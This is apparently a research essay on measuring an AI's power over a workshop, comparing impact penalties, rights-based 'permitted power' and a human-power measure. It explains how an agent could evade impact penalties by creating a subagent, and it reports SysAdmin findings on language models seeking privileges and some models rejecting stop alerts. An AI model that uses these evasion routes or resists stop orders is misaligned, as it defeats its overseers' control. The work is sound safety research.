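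An AI that is penalized for every change does best by building the workshop and keeping it, because the handover adds a penalty of 0.300 and a reward of only 0.2. The every-change score is also the same for burning the workshop down as for transferring it with perfect enforcement, because both lower the AI's POWER from 0.833 to 0.5. To distinguish the two, we would have to measure what people can do afterwards, as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes.

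The final comparison has a different fault, because it gives 0.033 both to an AI that hands over the workshop on the day it's finished and to one that runs it for ten years first. We can correct this by penalizing the AI each day for the gap between its POWER and what it would have had without building. An AI that keeps control for 30 days and gives it up for the other 335 days of the year gets a total penalty of 10.0 + 11.2, or 21.2. One that keeps control all year gets 121.7.

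### Why AUP counts losses as well as gains

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) applies the every-change score to each auxiliary goal separately. If we draw those goals from the same distribution as POWER's rewards and average the differences on the same scale, we get 0.333 for building and 0.300 for the transfer. These match the sizes of the changes in POWER because building makes no goal harder to achieve and the transfer makes none easier.

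When an action helps some goals and hurts others, the two measures can give different results. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with penalizing lost empowerment. An agent that replaces a dish of sushi with a vase may be able to reach as many states as before, so it isn't penalized for destroying the sushi.

Under AUP, planning to hand the workshop over also doesn't reduce the AI's penalty while it builds. AUP calculates the penalty as if the AI will go on to pursue each auxiliary goal as well as it can, and giving away a workshop rarely helps with those goals.

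In the paper that introduced AUP, Turner and colleagues count losses because designers may discover that they gave the AI the wrong goal. An AI that has already broken the equipment it needs can't pursue the corrected goal. In their tests, versions that penalized only losses disabled an off-switch and full AUP did not, which supports counting gains too. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same pattern in a related test, but they warn that penalizing every difference can get in the way of desirable changes, and a handover that people want is a desirable change.

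Both papers compare each action with doing nothing at that same step, which they call the *stepwise inaction baseline*. Comparing the present with a world where the AI never acted can lead the AI to undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Under several penalties that used the never-acted comparison, the robot rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the penalty would otherwise have continued for as long as the vase stayed intact.

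The daily charge on the workshop creates the same incentive, because the AI is still charged 0.033 a day after the handover and could reduce that to zero by demolishing the workshop. But the charge also gives the AI a reason to hand the workshop over quickly, since a handover undoes most of the gain from building it. The stepwise baseline removes both incentives.

Comparing with the starting state works even worse here. While the landowner's offer is open, the AI can build, so its POWER is already 0.833. Building and keeping the workshop therefore counts as no change, handing it over as a loss of 0.300, and turning the offer down as a loss of 0.333. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi test, agents that used the starting state as their baseline took a dish off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating it would have been an irreversible change from the starting state.

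Even "doing nothing" can be a poor standard of comparison. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, doing nothing while driving on a winding road means a crash, so the penalty ignores coffee that the driver spills in the car. Suppose the workshop burns down unless somebody tends the boiler. The stepwise penalty then counts each day the AI tends it as a new gain of 0.333. If the principal's staff take over the boiler, the transfer counts as a gain of 0.033 instead of a loss of 0.300.

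### Turner's increase-only version

In 2020, Turner proposed a revision of AUP for very capable agents. Its penalty no longer counts losses, so it wouldn't charge the AI for handing over the workshop:

penalty(s, a) = λ × max( V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) )

V and Q are now the highest expected total rewards for the agent's *own* goal. ∅ again means doing nothing, and λ is the weight the designer gives the penalty.

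Turner dropped the auxiliary goals because a clever agent could game them. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. The agent could build a machine that watches it and, whenever it starts working towards staying on, limits it to its original chance of succeeding. Its measured ability to stay on would then show no gain, however much power it gained for its real purpose. If the penalty uses the agent's real goal, the same machine would have to hold the agent back from that goal.

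He compares only future prospects, leaving out immediate reward, so that the agent isn't penalized for doing its job. He stopped counting losses to avoid discouraging cautious plans, which often make an agent less able to pursue its own goal. For example, an agent is no longer penalized for using up a one-off opportunity.

Turner also changed the scaling, so that his version divides by what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. The original AUP divides by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, so its penalty is 0.333/0.5, or 0.67, for building the workshop but only 0.300/0.833, or 0.36, for the transfer. The penalty for a given change shrinks as the agent becomes more powerful. Turner thought that going from 90% to 99% of the attainable reward was more worrying than going from 50% to 90%, because the first probably involves taking power away from people.

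In the off-switch test, the original version without forward planning disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less, while the revised version did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. The test used one small grid world, and Turner left open whether the revision would produce mild behaviour in richer ones.

Under the new scaling, if rewards depend only on the state and building is the AI's best action, the numerator and denominator differ only by a factor of γ. The penalty is then about λ whether the AI gains a workshop or a corkscrew, so the unscaled figures are more useful for comparing transfers.

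Using the agent's own goal has a drawback too, because the penalty can miss a gain in power. In the earlier draw of rewards, idle was worth 0.20 and tables 0.91. For an AI with that goal, building raises the best attainable reward by 0.71, and the transfer then lowers it to 0.27 without a penalty. But for one in five random goals, an idle workshop is the best outcome, so the AI incurs no penalty for building even though its POWER rises by 0.333. If its designers later change its goal, it will already have that unpenalized power.

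### Power over a workshop that doesn't exist yet

The gain from building was large because the landowner's offer would lapse. Suppose instead that the AI can build a workshop in 30 days at any time. POWER uses the best available policy, which includes building, so the AI's score already reflects a workshop it hasn't built yet. We can call this *latent ability*.

With a discount rate of 0.999 per day, an AI that has built nothing has a POWER of 0.823, compared with 0.833 once the workshop is finished. The transfer hardly lowers it, because if the guard stops the AI, it can build another. (As in the earlier rebuilding example, products count wherever the AI makes them, and the principal leaves her workshop idle.)

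| | Offer lapses | AI can build at any time |
|---|---|---|
| POWER without building | 0.500 | 0.823 |
| POWER after building | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| POWER after the transfer | 0.533 | 0.824 |
| Every change | 0.633 | 0.019 |
| Increases only | 0.333 | 0.010 |
| Final state against never building | 0.033 | 0.001 |

The numbers in the last column are small because most of the AI's power came from whatever lets it build, such as its money and tools, and the transfer didn't change those, so the small numbers aren't evidence that a finished workshop is harmless.

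Turner and colleagues found a small-scale version of this problem in AUP. In their example, the agent is switched off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps, and the auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch immediately gives a total reward of 250. Doing nothing for one step gives 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. AUP's penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, 1, although the agent gains about 250 by staying on.

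Their remedy is to use a model to simulate several more steps in which the agent does nothing after each choice, and to compare the results only then. By that point the off-switch has worked in one case and not in the other, so the penalty is large. The same method would detect the workshop if the landowner's offer lapsed within the simulated period. It wouldn't help if the AI could build at any time, because after a week of doing nothing the AI could still start.

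### Power placed in a second system

AUP measures what *this* agent could achieve. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could therefore put power into a second system that serves the same goal, which he calls a *subagent*. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button. Its penalty depends on how well it could get a robot onto a red button, and parts for a second robot lie nearby. With the stepwise baseline, the trick works like this:

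1. The robot assembles the parts. Its own quickest route to the red button stays the same, so it pays no penalty.
2. It programs the second robot to wait for two turns and then do whatever best gets the blue button pressed.
3. It switches the second robot on. The penalty depends on how well the first robot could reach the red button if it set off now. Since the second robot waits for two turns, it can't get in the way, and the answer is the same as before.
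4. The first robot then does nothing for ever. The penalty compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so it stays at zero.

The second robot has no penalty of its own and can become as powerful as it likes.

Comparing with a world where the first robot never acted prevents only part of this. In another of Armstrong's layouts, the short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. The first robot would be penalized for coming near the red button, so it has to take a long detour. A second robot can take the short route without a penalty, because the penalty depends only on how quickly the first robot could get the red button pressed. The second robot still can't press the red button without a penalty, since the first could then get the red-button reward just by waiting. The penalty therefore limits the robots' actions but no longer limits what they are able to do.

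The trick works only if the first robot gives up some control. If the first robot could shout "go south" and the second would obey, the second robot's abilities would count as the first robot's own.

Suppose that, in the workshop example, the landowner's offer is about to expire. The AI irrevocably arranges for a second AI to hold the only passwords from the day the workshop opens. The second AI shares the builder's goal but ignores its orders, and it leaves the workshop idle for now.

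| What the AI does | Every change | Increases only | Final state against never building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds and keeps the workshop | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Builds it and transfers it to the principal | 0.633 | 0.333 | 0.033 |
| Builds it for the second AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores rank building for the second AI as the safest choice. If the second AI then makes tables forever, the builder still has only one outcome and a POWER of 0.5. The tables do affect the AUP penalty, because AUP compares the goals one by one, and the difference between a random reward for tables and one for idle averages 0.333. But the penalty would be the same if the second AI could make nothing except tables, so it still doesn't measure the second AI's power to make anything else.

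A reply to Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that looking ahead solves much of the problem. The model would include whatever the second system does while the first does nothing, and designers could choose auxiliary goals that any second system would affect. One such goal would reward every state except the one that existed before the second system was created. Armstrong answers that this again restricts only what the second system does. He adds that the penalty for creating the second system would have to be higher than the penalty for other useful plans, and that a system with fine control over the auxiliary goals might keep the creation penalty lower. The reply accepts that this comparison matters, but maintains that the penalty would reflect whatever the second system did to the world.

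Armstrong also considers penalties that don't refer to any particular agent. One, called *twenty billion questions*, compares the expected values of a huge number of facts about the world with what they would have been if the AI had never acted. Building a second system doesn't evade this penalty, because changes count no matter who causes them. But the penalty limits changes to the world and doesn't measure anybody's power.

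Turner hoped that his 2020 revision would also prevent the trick, since an agent that held down its measured ability would be hindering its own goal. Armstrong answered with an example that depends on timing. Suppose the second system takes 30 days to build and is programmed to hold the builder back for one day if it is ready on time. If the builder works today, the second system is ready on day 30 and starts pursuing the goal on day 31. If the builder rests today, the second system is ready on day 31 and starts at once. The builder's prospects are the same either way, so working never counts as an increase over doing nothing. Once the second system is running, the builder does nothing and so incurs no penalty.

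Turner basically agreed with Armstrong that an agent can undermine AUP by restricting its own future actions. He also took the fact that the problem had survived all his changes as evidence that it was harder than the others. But earlier objections to AUP had turned out to be about design choices that could be fixed, and he said he would be surprised if this problem couldn't be solved.

### When a human owner is like a second system

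An AI that gives a workshop to its human principal also puts power where the measure doesn't count it. This is usually the purpose of the transfer, because the principal has her own goals. She resembles Armstrong's second robot only if she would use the workshop as the AI wants without the AI telling her. If she simply approves whatever the AI recommends, the AI can still direct the workshop through her, and its POWER already includes that control.

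The comparison needs particular care when the AI chooses the recipient. Suppose five people would accept the workshop, of whom four would each permanently make a different product and the fifth would leave it idle. Before choosing, the AI can bring about any of the five outcomes, so its POWER is 0.833. After an irreversible transfer that shuts it out completely, its POWER is 0.5. But if the AI wants tables and gives the workshop to the table maker, it gets its tables as surely as if it had kept the passwords. The fall in POWER is real, since the AI can't change its mind later, but the AI has already used the power it gave up to choose the outcome it wanted.

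We can't fix this by counting every recipient's power as the AI's. In a comment on *Subagents and impact measures*, a reader attributes the loophole to the penalty's failure to distinguish humans from subagents, and warns that one simple repair would give the AI a reason to stop people from becoming too capable. In the workshop, counting power this way would penalize the AI for handing over to anyone who could run the machines well.

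An assessor should therefore find out who chose the new owner, and what the new owner planned to do with the workshop before she dealt with the AI. If the principal names the new owner before the AI starts building, and the AI can't influence either of them, it can't pick someone who happens to want tables.

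## Counting only what the AI is permitted to do

Signing the workshop over doesn't lower the AI's POWER as long as the AI keeps the passwords, because POWER is calculated from the best policy available, lawful or not. If we leave out policies that violate somebody's rights, the same formula gives a second number, which can fall as soon as the deed takes effect.

### Permitted power and the excess

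The second number is the AI's *permitted power*, the power it would have if it could use only policies that respect others' rights:

permitted POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ max over π in L of V(s, γ, R, π) − R(s) ]

L is the set of policies that respect others' rights, and V is now the AI's expected total discounted reward from following policy π. This unpublished measure adapts Turner and colleagues' POWER to the workshop example.

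Suppose the principal owns the workshop and authorizes no use of it. The AI may only leave it idle, so its permitted power is the average of one random reward, 1/2. If she authorizes making chairs, the AI may choose between making them and leaving the workshop idle, and its permitted power is 2/3. Authorizing two, three or all four products raises it to 3/4, 4/5 or 5/6.

The *excess* is the AI's ability, as measured by ordinary POWER, minus its permitted power. It measures how much the AI could gain by violating rights. If the principal authorizes nothing and her guard stops an unauthorized attempt with probability p,

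excess = (5/6 − p/3) − 1/2 = (1 − p)/3

If she authorizes chairs and the AI keeps its licence after a failed attempt at another product, the excess is half as large, (1 − p)/6.

| What the principal authorizes | p | Ability | Permitted power | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.533 | 0.500 | 0.033 |
| Chairs | 0 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Chairs | 0.9 | 0.683 | 0.667 | 0.017 |
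| All four products | any | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0 |

The same subtraction works for empowerment. An AI that may only leave the workshop idle has a permitted empowerment of zero bits, so all its empowerment is excess. That excess is 2.32 bits without enforcement and 0.20 bits at p = 0.9.

These figures assume that the AI can't get permission by asking. Asking doesn't violate anyone's rights, so the AI may ask for whichever product suits its goal. If the principal would grant a single request with probability 0.5, the AI's permitted power is 2/3 before she has authorized anything. An AI that is better at persuading her has more permitted power.

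### Why a penalty needs both numbers

If a designer subtracts permitted power from the AI's reward, signing the workshop over reduces the penalty from 0.833 to 0.5, whether or not the AI keeps the passwords. An AI with any use for the passwords therefore does best by signing the deed and keeping the passwords. A penalty on permitted power alone doesn't count control without title, which is the case that should worry the principal most.

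A penalty on the excess alone would apply to that AI, but not to one whose principal authorizes all four products, because the excess is then zero even though the AI has full control of the workshop. An AI could also reduce its excess without giving up any control by persuading its principal to grant a broader licence.

An assessor should therefore report ability and permitted power together. If ability is 0.833 and permitted power is 0.5, the AI can do more than it is allowed to, and the principal needs to change the locks. If both are 0.833, the principal has allowed the AI to do everything it can do, so better locks won't help, and she should check whether she meant to allow all of it.

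### Claims, liberties, powers and immunities

To calculate permitted power, we need a rulebook that determines which policies violate somebody's rights. The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld gave the standard account of the distinctions such a rulebook must make. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he complains that lawyers confuse legal relations with the physical facts that give rise to them. They use "property" to mean both a piece of land and someone's rights in it, and switch between the two meanings.

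He quotes the legal historians Pollock and Maitland on an early form of law in which a person who received a right over land didn't fully have it until he had used it. Using it could mean turning his cattle out on the pasture or hanging a thief on the gallows. Under a rule like that, the principal might not own the workshop until she had run the lathe herself.

Hohfeld's scheme, reproduced in *Hohfeld on Rights*, matches each of four kinds of right with a position held by somebody else. After the sale of the workshop to the principal, they look like this (he called a liberty a "privilege"):

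| The principal's right | What it means for the workshop | The AI's matching position |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The AI must keep off the machines | Duty |
| Liberty | She may run the lathe or leave it idle | No claim that she do otherwise |
| Power | She can sell the workshop or license the AI to use it | Liability: her decision changes what the AI may do |
| Immunity | The AI can't end her ownership by its own act | Disability |

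An AI isn't a legal person, so someone else may bear the duty in law, but a modeller can still treat that duty as a limit on the AI's policies.

Confusing a claim with a liberty changes the score. If the principal licenses the AI to make chairs, it may make them or leave the workshop idle, so its permitted power is 2/3. If the contract obliges it to make chairs, leaving the workshop idle would violate the principal's claim, so only one permitted outcome is left and permitted power is 1/2.

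Claims and liberties determine what the AI may do today, and powers determine how that can change. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) describes a Hohfeldian power as an institutional ability to alter legal relations deliberately, for example by transferring ownership. Suppose the principal lets the AI sign licences on her behalf and doesn't rule out licences to itself. A list of its current permissions would include no right to use the machines. But the AI may sign itself a licence tonight and make tables tomorrow, so its permitted power is already 0.833.

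She can prevent this with an immunity. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) explains that a person has an immunity when someone else lacks the power to change her legal position. If her contract voids any licence the AI grants itself, the AI's permitted power returns to 0.5.

### When the AI can sell but may not

A legal power also differs from a permission. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot formalized this difference in a logic where one act can *count as* another. They write A ⇒ₛ B to mean that bringing about A counts as bringing about B in institution s. For example, a raised hand counts as a bid only if the auction's rules make it one.

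*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), which describes eFLINT, a programming language for rules, draws on their work. It separates what someone can physically do, what she is permitted to do, and what legal effect her act has, and points out that a person can have the power to do something she isn't permitted to do.

Suppose the principal licenses the AI to make all four products. As in the earlier example, the AI could also sell the workshop to buy a fishing boat, its sixth outcome. Several arrangements are possible:

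- **The AI has the legal power to sell, but not permission.** The principal registered it as her agent and then told it not to sell. Its signature still counts as hers, so the sale goes through. Its ability is 6/7, or 0.857, its permitted power is 0.833, and the excess is 0.024.
- **It has permission but not the legal power.** She told it to go ahead but never registered it as her agent, so the registrar refuses the sale. Ability and permitted power are both 0.833.
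- **It has both, but its account at the registry is locked.** It has no practical ability to sell, and the scores are again both 0.833.

The first arrangement is the dangerous one, and telling the AI again not to sell wouldn't reduce the excess. Cancelling its registration would.

*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Amsterdam, describes something close to the excess. It models a shop that sells goods for their owner, loosely based on a dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection. The model is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark what is available and an action can happen only when the tokens it needs are in place. When the shop goes bankrupt, it loses its legal power to sell the goods, but it can still sell them because they are still on the shelf. Marino and colleagues call this an *illegitimate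 ability*.

Marino and colleagues use a yes-or-no test of whether the agent has a legal power that covers each action it could take right now. An AI that needs one more step to reach the machines can pass, whereas the excess counts whatever it could reach later. An AI with the power but not the permission to sell the workshop also passes, because the test requires a power, not a permission.

Their model also doesn't specify whether an act without legal power takes effect anyway, which a measure of power has to specify. If a careless buyer would pay the AI without checking the registry, the AI can get its boat even after the principal cancels its registration.

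### Rights as the moves a player may make

Economists have disagreed about whether a right concerns outcomes or actions. Amartya Sen represented a right as a say over pairs of outcomes. If I have a right over x and y, and I prefer x, society must rank x above y. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, in *Individual Rights Revisited*, argue that this often conflicts with what we ordinarily mean by a right and misses important kinds of rights. They instead describe rights with a game in which each player is permitted certain moves and the outcome depends on what everyone chooses.

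The sale of a workshop shows why the game is a better fit. The principal may offer it for sale or not, and a buyer may accept or refuse. The workshop is sold only if she offers it and the buyer accepts. A right over the outcomes "sold" and "unsold" would give the principal too much, since she can't make anyone buy.

Permitted power restricts the AI's policies, not the outcomes, so it uses the game version. Removing forbidden products from the list gives the right answer only when the AI acts alone. Suppose the principal authorizes no use by the AI but licenses a carpenter to make tables, who makes them whenever the AI suggests it. The suggestion doesn't violate anyone's rights, and the AI can choose between tables and idle, so its permitted power is 2/3. In the multiplayer version of POWER, we take the maximum over the AI's permitted actions and keep everyone else's strategies unchanged.

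In reply, Sen returned to his critics' own question of how a society decides which moves each player may make. Someone has to answer that question for an AI before anyone can calculate its permitted power.

### Comparing what an AI takes with what its task needs

A measure can avoid needing a complete rulebook by comparing an AI's conduct with what its task required. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), which studies language models that administer a computer, defines power-seeking as trying to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task needs. For example, a model that has to create a read-only account for an auditor would be seeking power if it also gave itself unrestricted access.

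The study covered seven models released in 2025 and early 2026. In each run, a model worked on ten tasks in a row in a sandboxed Linux system, with up to 25 turns per task. The instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both, or neither. Each model completed ten runs in each of these four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

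A judge, itself a language model, read the records and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%, for power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of the flags and rejected 11. After correction for the judge's errors, the rates were:

| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 0.00% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
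| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |

The termination threat didn't make power-seeking more common. The uncorrected rate was 1.00% with the threat alone and 2.00% with neither change. The rate varied more with the number of turns a model needed for a task, from 1.0% for five or fewer to 8.7% for 16 to 20.

Some of this was probably confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them without instructions, guessing what they involved. Azarm and colleagues regard some of the flagged behaviour as hallucination. The low rates also depend on the judge. The reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks it had passed, though they found no errors in that sample. The judge also had instructions to overlook unnecessary use of administrator rights where this is standard practice.

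SysAdmin measures how models behave. All seven models had the same tools in the same kind of sandbox, so plain POWER would score them equally, but their rates of power-seeking ranged from zero to more than 5%. In the test's positive control, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same abilities but was instructed to acquire privileges and persist despite signals to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 runs.

A low rate therefore shows that a model seldom uses its excess under the conditions tested, but not that the excess is small.

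A principal may also permit more than a task needs. Suppose she permits the AI to make all four products but today asks only for chairs. An AI that also sets up the machines for tables goes beyond its task but stays within its permission. SysAdmin's definition would count this setup as overreach, but the setup adds nothing to the excess.

### Where the rules come from

If a rulebook is in ordinary language, someone has to translate it into a form that a program can check. Wiles, whose robotic guard dog ran on an executable contract, also asked GPT-4 in January 2024 to translate four English rules into code. He accepted all four translations and found only later that three were wrong. One rule required a secretary to write down anything her manager was obliged to do, but the code never checked whether the person was a manager. Another required a satellite to stay 200 kilometres from the International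 Space Station, but the code measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude.

The test was small and the model is now old, but this kind of error matters. Suppose the principal's rule is that the workshop manager may run the machines, but the code doesn't check who the manager is. The program would then treat the AI as authorized, calculate its permitted power as 0.833, and report an excess of zero even though the AI was running the lathe without permission.

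A robot can also learn the rules from people's objections. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes an early system that does this. It stores rules such as "don't throw away anything that somebody owns", along with the probability that each person owns each object. If the probability that a wallet belongs to Alexis is 75%, the robot won't throw it away unless its user has set the threshold for obeying the rule above 75%.

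A simulated test of the system used 20 coloured blocks, five belonging to each of three people and five to nobody. When the system knew the owners and learned whether each action was allowed on every block, its rules were right 99.5% of the time. When it learned this for only a quarter of the blocks, they were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for assuming that everything was allowed. When told to throw away every block it was allowed to, the system made 6.3 mistakes on average, while a robot that couldn't learn would have made 15.

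In a demonstration, a real robot refused a new user's order to throw away an object that it believed was someone else's. The user then claimed to be the object's only owner and repeated the order, and the robot obeyed. This is a weakness because, under such rules, anyone who walks into the workshop and says "this is mine, make whatever you like" raises the AI's permitted power from 0.5 to 0.833. An AI could therefore increase its permitted power just by finding someone willing to say this.

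Today's language models have learned much of what people think about ownership, so a designer might let them judge who owns what. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared language models' judgements with people's. They wrote 42 scenarios in which two or more parties have some claim to the same thing, and asked 108 people in China and 24 language model configurations to divide 100 points among the claimants. Each configuration answered each question five times.

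On average, the models' answers looked fairly similar to people's. Two people agreed on 70.0% of points and a person and a model on 69.8%, but two models agreed on 82.9%. The models also divided ownership more evenly than people did. They reached a common view in 28 scenarios, compared with 18 for people, and split into distinct camps in 5, compared with 14 for people.

When a craftsman made something from another person's materials, people gave him a share 43 points smaller for a gold necklace than for a rabbit woven from grass. The models reduced his share by only 21 points. No scenario had an AI as the maker, but if the pattern carried over, models would favour an AI that built a workshop from another person's costly materials more than people would.

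The models' answers also differed most from people's in scenarios about transfers, such as a borrower who sells a music box to a buyer who suspects nothing. Xiao and colleagues asked for intuitions and told participants not to give a legal opinion, so even perfect agreement with people wouldn't show that a model could predict what a court would decide. They also didn't test whether a model acts on its answers. And dividing points between people doesn't settle who may act. If the lender gets 60 points and the buyer gets 40, we still don't know which of them may lock the music box away.

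### Disputed title and gaps in the rules

Suppose the seller dishonestly signed the workshop over to two people. One authorizes the AI to make only chairs, and the other only tables. The AI's permitted power is 2/3 whichever of them turns out to be the owner. On a strict reading, the AI must respect both claims until ownership is settled, so it may only leave the workshop idle and its permitted power is 1/2. On a lenient reading, it may rely on either claim, so it can choose among idle, chairs and tables, and its permitted power is 3/4. If the AI has full control, its actual power exceeds its permitted power by 0.333 on the strict reading and 0.083 on the lenient one. Until a court decides, an assessor should use the strict reading, because the lenient one lets the AI pick whichever claimant suits its goal.

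An AI may also doubt whether an order comes from the owner. In tests, Azarm and colleagues sent models a security alert that told them to abandon their work and included a code from their original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, arguing that they were attempts at manipulation because they arrived as user messages. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, sometimes asking for a digital signature that the system didn't use. If the rules don't define which messages count as orders to stop, the AI is left to decide when its permission has ended.

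Rulebooks also have gaps. Suppose the principal's contract allows chairs, forbids tables, and doesn't mention shelves or crates. Tan and colleagues' robot treats anything not forbidden as allowed, which gives a permitted power of 4/5. For AI systems that may look for loopholes, Wiles prefers to treat anything not expressly permitted as unauthorized, which gives 2/3. With full control, the AI's excess is 0.033 under the first rule and 0.167 under the second.

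For an asset that belongs to somebody else, the strict default seems right, and it matches Grossman and Hart's view that the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. But if the lathe catches fire and the contract doesn't mention fires, switching the lathe off counts as a violation. The excess will then include things the principal would have wanted the AI to do, so she should authorize emergency measures in advance.

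Sometimes the AI can't obey every rule. In one branch of Marino and colleagues' example, a creditor seizes the goods while the shop still has a duty to sell them. Similarly, if a creditor takes the workshop's machines while the AI has a duty to make chairs, no policy respects everyone's rights, so permitted power is undefined. The modeller then has to suspend the duty or decide which breach is least bad.

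The AI may also have broken a rule already. Wiles gives the example of a cottage that must have no fence and no dog, but must have a fence and a warning sign if there is a dog. His program can't yet reason about what someone should do after a violation. If the AI has started the lathe without permission, the rule "don't start the lathe" no longer determines what it should do next. The principal needs to add another rule, such as "switch it off and tell me", before anyone can calculate the AI's permitted power from that state.

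## Measuring the owner's power as well as the AI's

Suppose the principal changes every lock in the workshop and the AI loses all access, but only the AI knows how to run the machines. The AI's POWER falls from 0.833 to 0.5, and its excess over permitted power falls to zero. By every measure so far the transfer has worked, yet the principal can't use the machines. To detect this problem, we also have to measure what she can do with the workshop.

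Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a measure of human power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They designed it as an objective that AI systems would try to increase, but an assessor can also use it to judge a transfer.

### How the measure works

The measure roughly counts the goals a person could achieve, giving more weight to the ones she could achieve reliably. The calculation has five steps:

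1. **Goals.** A goal is a set of states. "Tables", for example, is the set of end states in which the workshop makes tables. The list of possible goals has to be wide enough that whatever happens fulfils at least one of them. The AI doesn't try to guess which goal the person really has.
2. **Expectations.** For each goal, the model predicts how useful each action looks to her. She has beliefs about what other people will do, and she expects the AI to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out.
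3. **Bounded rationality.** Some of the time she follows a habit. Otherwise she picks better-looking actions more often than worse ones, and a parameter β sets how reliably she picks the best.
4. **Chance of success.** V is the probability that she reaches the goal, given her predicted behaviour, other people's predicted behaviour and the policy the AI actually follows.
5. **Total.** Her power, in bits, is W = log₂ Σ V^ζ, where the sum runs over all the goals.

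The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which makes reliable control count for more. Heitzig and Potham set it to 2 in their experiment. With that value, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2 and a power of 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, she can reach any of four outcomes with a chance of 1/2 each, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and her power is 0 bits.

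The 2025 paper's successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives the same formula from a list of axioms. One axiom requires that adding a goal a person can't reach leaves her power unchanged, and another that her powers in two unconnected settings add up. The axioms require ζ to be greater than 1 but don't require it to be 2. The argument for 2 is that it makes the scale symmetrical, so that with k goals, full control scores log₂ k and pure chance scores −log₂ k.

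The new version also discounts V for delay and takes the model of human behaviour as an input. It contains no experiment but announces a companion paper on estimating the measure at scale and testing the approach.

### The principal's power over the workshop

Suppose the principal is fully rational and knows how everyone, including the AI, will react to her. Her choice for the workshop takes effect with probability q, and otherwise the workshop stands idle. If she wants it idle, she succeeds for certain. If she wants one of the four products, she succeeds with probability q. With ζ = 2,

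W = log₂(1 + 4q²)

| q | Principal's W | Her empowerment, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.06 bits | 0.20 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| 0.9 | 2.08 bits | 1.92 bits |
| 1 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

These are new calculations from the published definition. Because W squares each chance, control that works one time in ten adds less to her measured power under W than under empowerment.

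A deed that leaves q unchanged does not increase the principal's power as measured by W. If the machines did not respond to her commands before the deed was signed and still do not afterwards, she has formal authority without real authority, and W is 0 both before and after. If she already had working passwords, W was 2.32 bits before she owned the machines.

The principal's gain and the AI's loss don't have to match:

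| After the deed | AI's POWER | Principal's W |
|---|---|---|
| The AI keeps the passwords and leaves the workshop idle whatever she says | 0.833 | 0 bits |
| The AI keeps the passwords and carries out all her orders | 0.833 | 2.32 bits |
| The AI loses access, and nobody else can run the machines | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| The AI loses access, and she can run the machines | 0.5 | 2.32 bits |

The second row needs careful reading. Unlike POWER, W depends on the policy the AI actually follows, so it is higher when the AI obeys. The owner does have 2.32 bits, but only as long as the AI goes along with her.

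With the discount in the 2026 version, W also depends on how quickly she gets what she wants. Suppose the workshop is idle and she can get any product she wants, but only by winning a court case that takes a year. At a discount rate of 0.999 per day, each product counts as a 0.69 chance of getting it, and W is 1.55 bits instead of 2.32.

### Norms about who takes orders from whom

The formula has no term for ownership, but norms can enter it through a person's expectations about other people and through that person's habits. The 2025 paper treats these as almost the only inputs that carry social meaning. In its traffic example, a robot uses the fact that people drive on the right to predict that most drivers will expect others to do the same. The robot therefore drives on the right too, because collisions would reduce people's power.

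A norm about ownership could work in the same way. Suppose human staff run the workshop and take orders from whoever the register lists as its owner. The deed might then raise q from 0.05 to 0.95, and W from 0.01 to 2.20 bits. If the staff instead take orders from whoever pays their wages, the deed changes nothing until the new owner starts paying them. Permitted power differs because it excludes forbidden policies whether or not anybody obeys the norm.

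The principal's beliefs affect W separately from what the staff would do. Suppose the staff would carry out any order she gave, but she is sure they would ignore her. All five orders then look equally useless to her, so the model has her pick one at random. Each goal has a 1/5 chance of being achieved, and W is −2.32 bits. Convincing her that the staff respect the deed would raise W by 4.64 bits, even though the staff would behave no differently.

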